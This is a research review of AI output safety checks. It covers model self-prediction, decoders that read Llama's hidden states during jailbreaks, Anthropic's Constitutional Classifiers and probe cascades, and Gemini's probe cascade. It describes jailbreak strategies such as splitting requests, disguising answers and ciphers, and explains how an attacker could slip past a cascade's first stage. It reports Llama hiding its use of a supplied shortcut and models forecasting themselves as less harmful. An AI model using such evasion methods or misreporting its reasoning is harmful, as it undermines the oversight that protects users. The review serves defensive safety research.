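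One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of several school and university subjects. The model then had to predict these rates. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
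| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's answers predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, and frontier models showed no more self-knowledge than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe a typical AI assistant rather than themselves. Models could have shown more self-knowledge in at least some evaluations, because most of the reliably measurable variation on tests of whether agents follow company policies was specific to individual models.

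Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower the predicted rate by 15 percentage points on evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour. Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author of a patch hardly changed its rating. The two results are compatible because the model can inspect a patch, whereas a forecast of its future behaviour leaves more room for a flattering assumption.

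Forecasting rates is also a different task from judging one finished answer. A model that cannot predict how often it gives in to users might still recognise that it has just done so. Blandfort and Pawar's results are therefore a reason not to treat a model's promises as evidence of safety, but a much weaker reason to distrust its confessions or reviews.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour helps only partly. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

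### Evidence that the model doesn't put into words

If the hidden states contain information that a model leaves out of its reports, another network might be able to express it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a network for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reads the hidden states at a middle layer and describes each token with 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a copy of Llama with an adapter, receives only these concepts and a question, such as what the assistant is thinking about.

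The encoder and decoder first trained together to predict how passages of web text continued. The decoder then trained on questions about what Llama assumed about its users. Neither stage included jailbreaks. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't tailor its list of concepts to the expected answer.

Huang and colleagues tested the system by applying three kinds of jailbreak to 50 harmful requests and keeping the resulting prompts that made Llama give dangerous instructions. They counted how often the decoder's answer showed awareness of the harmful action, and compared this with the results of asking Llama itself. On a jailbreak that presents the request as part of a dream, the decoder showed awareness in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. The decoder used only the hidden states of the prompt, whereas some of the comparisons gave Llama its full answer.

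The result varied with the jailbreak. On one that disguises the request as a storytelling game, the limit of 16 concepts discarded much of the relevant information, and removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The researchers also chose the best of three questions for each method and jailbreak. All the test prompts were successful jailbreaks, so the figures don't measure how often the decoder would report a harmful plan when there was none.

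A second experiment used questions about large prime numbers that Llama couldn't answer. The user's message included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to attribute its answer to a clever calculation. Decoders that read the hidden states mentioned the shortcut far more often than Llama did, and the version without the concept limit did best.

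The decoder's explanations also need checking. When asked about Llama's refusals, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time, whereas Llama usually cited the user's safety. Huang and colleagues found a related concept active in 48 of 50 cases. But the automatic description of that concept covers full stops as well as legal contexts, so this finding only weakly supports the decoder's explanation.

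These experiments show that poor verbal reports don't prove the information is missing from the hidden states. They don't show whether a classification head would share the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured only in written verdicts. A head that scores the tokens of an answer reads hidden states that the generator computed before anyone asked for a rating. Such a head would avoid the bias if it arises when the model turns the evidence into a verdict, but would share it if the generator already represents its own harmful text as less harmful.

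A head that reads the end of an added question is more exposed, because the model has begun to form a verdict by that point. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a suffix probe, but it judged only the user's prompt, which the generator hadn't written, so their results don't settle the question for a model's own output either.

A developer could test for the bias by placing the same answers in the model's turn and in a user message, then comparing the head's scores. The test would need both harmful and harmless answers, since moving any text may change its score. It would also need answers from the model itself and from other models, because a bias that depends on authorship could otherwise go unnoticed.

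## Separate classifiers, and systems that combine them with a head

A separate classifier doesn't use the generator's hidden states, so it can't inherit any leniency in them towards the generator's own text. However, running a separate model takes extra computation, and the classifier isn't fully independent, because both models may have learned from similar data. Anthropic and Google have combined separate checks with heads to reduce the computation, and their results show how much each part adds.

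### What separation buys and what it costs

A separate classifier works with any generator whose text it can read. Many companies build products on a model that runs on another company's servers and returns only text. They can't train a head on that model's layers, but they can add a separate classifier, and the same classifier can check the text of several generators.

The developer can also update the generator and a separate classifier independently. A head on the generator's layers may need a new threshold or new weights after the generator is updated, whereas a separate classifier still reads ordinary text. Retraining the classifier can affect the generator's answers to harmless questions only through false alarms.

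Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who built Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, designed their training process around such updates. They start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and block. For chemistry, the allowed list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted ones. Language models write example prompts and answers for every rule, then translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. The same examples could train a head, so this part of the method doesn't require a separate classifier.

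Separation does remove the conflict between writing text well and classifying it well. The classifier for answers in this system is itself a language model with a linear head, and it trains on a joint loss:

L = λ · L_text + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ)

Here L_text measures how badly the model predicts the next token, pₜ is the head's score after t tokens, y is the label of the whole answer, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. L_text is included only to keep the model from overfitting to the labels. Users never read this model's text, so they won't notice if learning to classify makes it worse at writing.

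The main drawback of a separate classifier is the extra computation. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token. That would add 15% to the computation of a generator with 27 billion weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of that generator needs about 377,000 operations per token, which is about 20,000 times fewer than the classifier needs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost.

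The delay a separate classifier adds depends on whether it reads the prompt or the answer. A small classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the generator, so it needn't delay the first word. When it reads the answer, it can start on each token only after the generator has chosen that token, so it is always at least one step behind. A head produces its score while the generator is still working on the next token.

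Developers usually choose a classifier smaller than the generator to limit cost, and attackers can exploit the difference in capability. If the generator can follow an obscure language or a cipher and the classifier can't, a request written that way may pass the check and get an answer. A classifier as capable as the generator would remove this difference but roughly double the cost of running the system.

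### Mistakes that separate models share

Models with separate weights can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

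On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both answered a question wrong picked the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same option on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

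Using a model from another company helps less than a developer might hope. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. In the researchers' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore share more mistakes than two mediocre ones from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were closer in size, at 6.6 points for a shared developer, 7.6 for a shared architecture and 5 for the same difference in accuracy.

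The comparison with random choice probably overstates how much of this agreement comes from the models. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so people who took the same test would also agree on many errors. The measure also doesn't apply directly to safety, because a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer. For a safety classifier, the important measure is how often it misses the harmful answers that the generator fails to refuse.

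In another experiment that comes closer to that, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, and in some cases it especially inflated the scores of models from its own company. A safety classifier would similarly miss the generator's mistakes if both were wrong in the same way about what is dangerous.

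This could affect Anthropic's classifiers, most of which are fine-tuned Claude models that guard other Claude models. Their weights differ from those of the models they guard, but their training histories are related. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare these classifiers only with each other and with a probe, so their results don't show whether a classifier from an unrelated family would catch different attacks.

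### Two classifiers, then one that reads the whole exchange

Anthropic's first system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier scored the answer token by token without access to the prompt, so it might not recognise a coded answer. The prompt classifier therefore also learned to block attempts to set up a code with the generator.

The team's main goal was to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. According to Anthropic's announcement, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. In one apparent success, the classifier had flagged the answer, but a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through.

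An improved version, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, increased computation by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a week-long public demonstration, 339 participants with some skill at jailbreaking then attacked it in more than 300,000 conversations. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal.

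Two features of the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have retrained them after studying the successful attacks.

Later tests exposed two weaknesses that came from judging prompts and answers separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. These methods also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The gap between the two suggests that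 other attacks might reduce accuracy even less.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (ICLR 2026) replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It used 50% more computation than the previous pair because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one. The next two systems reduced the computation again.

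| System | Relative added computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the last system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

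The same summary says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table doesn't support such a large improvement. The 0.38% is based on only 19 conversations, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. On production traffic, Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier system refused 0.073%, so the last system reduced refusals by about a third, though it refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

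### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a dearer one only on the cases that look suspicious. If the first stage costs C₁ and passes on a share f of the traffic to a second stage that costs C₂, the total is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

Suppose a probe uses 0.1% of the generator's computation and passes 5% of traffic to a classifier as large as the generator. The cascade then uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the generator's computation, compared with 100% for running the large classifier on everything. Harmful exchanges are normally so rare that f, the fraction of traffic passed on, depends almost entirely on how much harmless traffic the probe passes on.

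Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested such cascades in 2025 on their biological-weapons prompts. The second stage was always a fully retrained copy of their largest model. For the first stage they tried probes, a single retrained layer and small separate classifiers, and they varied the share of prompts sent to the second stage. Both kinds of head, the probes and the retrained layer, did better than the small classifiers for the same amount of computation. The best cascades used less than a tenth as much computation as the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

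The best head depends on the budget. With a limit of 5%, a retrained layer that uses 4.25% leaves enough for the second stage to examine only 0.75% of prompts, while an EMA probe that uses 0.1% leaves enough for 4.9%. Below that limit, the probe made the better first stage, although the retrained layer is the better classifier.

At some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, even though its first stage was weaker. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this gain to errors that the two stages didn't share. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, a classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 others. Suppose a probe in front of it passes on 99 of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. If the two make mistakes independently, the cascade catches about 94 harmful exchanges and raises only about 50 false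 alarms. If both stages wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges, all 1,000 false alarms remain.

The first production cascade in the table used two exchange classifiers. The first stage was about a third the size of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and sent it roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline would have cut compute threefold without a first stage.

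The first stage used 77% of the compute, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe, which uses almost none. This alone would lower the relative compute from 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also passed only 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, compared with 10% for the small classifier, which further lowers the relative compute to the 3.5 shown in the table.

The probe can be imprecise, because users notice at most a delay when it escalates an exchange that the system doesn't refuse. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, while the complete system refuses 0.05%, so about 110 exchanges go to the second stage for every one that ends in a refusal.

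For escalated exchanges, the system combines the logits of both stages:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The 2025 cascades used the first stage only as a gate and discarded its score afterwards. Keeping the score requires no extra computation, because the probe has already produced it.

### Whether the last system resists attack better

The last system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the most robust they tested, has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which we can use to calculate the range of true rates that fit each count.

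| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

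The last interval includes the measured rates of all three earlier systems. If the last system had the same true rate as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the cascade's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. With only one success, the interval would exclude the first system's rate after about 300,000 attempts and the cascade's after about 635,000.

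Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats attempts as independent. An attacker may refine one idea over thousands of attempts, and a single gifted participant can also change the count.

The tests differed in other ways too. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers, but a newer generator may refuse more attacks by itself. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier. They also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting them, though some would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

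No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. It is encouraging that none was found for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but only a limited set of attackers tried.

The evidence on computation is much firmer because it doesn't depend on a handful of rare events. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the last system resists attack about as well as the cascade before it, using an eighth of the computation.

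### Why a probe can add to a separate classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their probe with their two separate classifiers on the fixed collection of about 7,000 attacks from their tests of the training loss. They ranked the attacks by each checker's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. So the probe was not the most redundant of the three, even though it reads the layers of the model that an attacker is trying to fool.

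Agreement matters because a second check helps only with what the first one misses. Suppose two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss the same case only 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to 2.8%. At 0.5 it is 5.5%, and at 1 the second check adds nothing. The reported correlations are between scores rather than misses, so they can't be used directly in this calculation, but the same reasoning applies.

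Averaging the probe's scores with those of the larger separate classifier let far fewer attacks through than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers helped only a little, although that pair needs more computation than the first.

For every pair, the team chose the weights that gave the best result on the test set, so all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the pair made up of the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well.

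The probe's scores may differ from those of the two separate classifiers because it was built differently. Both separate classifiers read the same text, went through the same kind of fine-tuning and learned from the same labels, while the probe applies a weighted sum to the hidden states of a much larger model. The probe's labels also differed slightly, and the team didn't report whether that affected the correlation. A poor classifier's scores would differ too, but that explanation is less likely because the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller separate classifier and nearly as many as the larger one.

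Sharing layers with the generator therefore doesn't make a head redundant with a separate classifier. In this test, the two classifiers with separate weights were the more redundant pair. But an attack that makes the generator comply might also lower the head's score, so that both fail together. The correlation between the head and a separate classifier doesn't measure that risk.

Anthropic says that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. For now, this is a plausible hypothesis. No experiment in the paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues isolates the effect. People attacked the final system as a whole, and the comparison of its parts used old attacks that nobody had aimed at the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that the opposite might be true, and the jailbreaks that Ding and colleagues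 studied did shift the hidden states.

The cascade also saved less compute in production than in offline tests. On the fixed collection, combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than that classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, which means the second stage ran on about 1% of exchanges. On real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the reduction in compute was closer to 18-fold. The team also noticed that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which makes it better suited to screening exchanges than to making the final decision.

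### Gemini's cascade

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests that applies two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, to a probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below t₀ and immediately flags those that score above t₁. It sends only prompts with scores in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for classification. Anthropic's system instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage, however high its score.

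The rule with two thresholds saves computation on obvious attacks, but it flags some prompts on the probe's score alone, so the probe's highest scores have to be very reliable. The team searched over many pairs of thresholds because the best range of scores for sending prompts to Flash may not be centred on the probe's usual cut-off.

On the team's weighted measure of false alarms and missed attacks, Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. A cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts on to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts passed on. The cascade therefore passes on roughly 2% of prompts, if those are of average length. The team also highlights a setting with a still lower error that passes on about 8%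 and would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash.

Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, evidently because when the probe was confident, it was right more often than Flash. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every level of spending, even though the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens wasn't counted. By itself, Pro missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash.

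The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also drew the final curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may make the best settings look slightly better than they are. They argue that this isn't a serious problem because they varied only one quantity. The large saving in computation is far more certain than the small gain in accuracy.

The second stage here is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model whose layers the probe reads, with an instruction to look for attacks. It therefore isn't strictly a separate classifier. The two stages share all their weights, but the instruction changes the hidden states, and the model can reason before giving a verdict. A developer can apparently get some of the benefit of a second check without training a second model. But if Flash hasn't learned that a technique is dangerous, neither stage is likely to catch it.

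### Fooling only the first stage

A cascade catches an attack only if the first stage passes it on and the second stage then flags it. If the first stage passes on a share d₁ of attacks and the second flags a share d₂ of those, the cascade catches

D = d₁ · d₂

which can never exceed d₁. Suppose both shares are 99% on ordinary attacks, so the cascade catches 98%. An attacker then finds a disguise that the first stage passes on only 20% of the time. The cascade now catches less than 20% of these attacks, even if the second stage would have recognised 99% of them. Had both classifiers examined everything, with either one able to block, the system would still have caught about 99%.

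Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a cascade may match the large classifier on a fixed set of attacks and still be easier to break, because an attack that gets past the weak model never reaches the strong one. The better result in their offline tests therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

Combining the scores doesn't solve the problem, since it happens only after escalation, and it can give the attacker a second advantage. Suppose the probe escalates anything with a logit above −3, and the final cut-off is 0. An attack that gets −2 from the probe and +2 from the separate classifier goes to the second stage, but the combined score is 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 2 = −0.2, so the answer goes through, even though the separate classifier alone would have blocked it. In other cases, adding the probe's score catches an attack that the classifier alone would have missed. The offline results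 suggest that this happens more often, at least with attacks that weren't designed to fool the probe.

Some features of a real system make the first stage harder to exploit. Anthropic's probe scores the exchange throughout the answer, so an attacker has to keep the score low until the last harmful sentence. The probe for Gemini reads only the prompt, so it has only one chance to flag an attack. Outside attackers also see only whether an answer arrived, not the probe's score, so it takes them longer to find a disguise that gets past the probe in particular.

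A developer can also lower the first threshold and accept more escalations. For the first of its cascades, Anthropic set this threshold so that the first stage escalated the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. That protects against disguises similar to those in the tests, but not necessarily against new ones.

Another precaution is to send a small random sample of traffic to the second stage regardless of the first score. If the sample covers 1% of exchanges, someone who makes 300 requests has a 95% chance of having at least one checked by the second stage. This could reveal a new disguise, and the developer could then add examples of it to the probe's training data, though it wouldn't block most individual attacks. Checking the sample adds about 1% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic.

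### Checks in current use

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade is a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. If it does, a second check that uses more compute looks for harm. To escape the first stage, an attacker has to hide the subject, which is probably harder than making a request sound innocent. But harmless biology questions also trigger the second stage, so the compute needed depends on how often users raise the topic. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly and can let most biology questions pass.

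Google's probes also run on public versions of Gemini, but the cascade measurements by Kramár and colleagues come from test sets rather than live traffic.

Anthropic has kept the combination of a probe and a classifier for newer models. It released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. NeuralTrust, which sells security products for AI systems, describes the model's cybersecurity checks as having two stages. A probe reads the internal activations on all traffic and sends the conversations it flags to a trained language-model classifier.

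The rules these checks enforce have become more specific. According to NeuralTrust, Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, because developers need to find bugs in their own programs. The safeguards still block the same work on compiled programs, where the person asking is more likely to be an attacker. A filter that recognised only the topic of cybersecurity couldn't make this distinction, so the second stage has to identify what kind of help the user wants.

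A system can also pass a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, the system hands the conversation to Opus 4.8, which is less capable. After a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if every flag led to a refusal.

Vetted customers who work as computer security testers can also have some blocks on Opus 5 lifted. A refusal trained into the generator's weights would be much harder to remove for only one customer.
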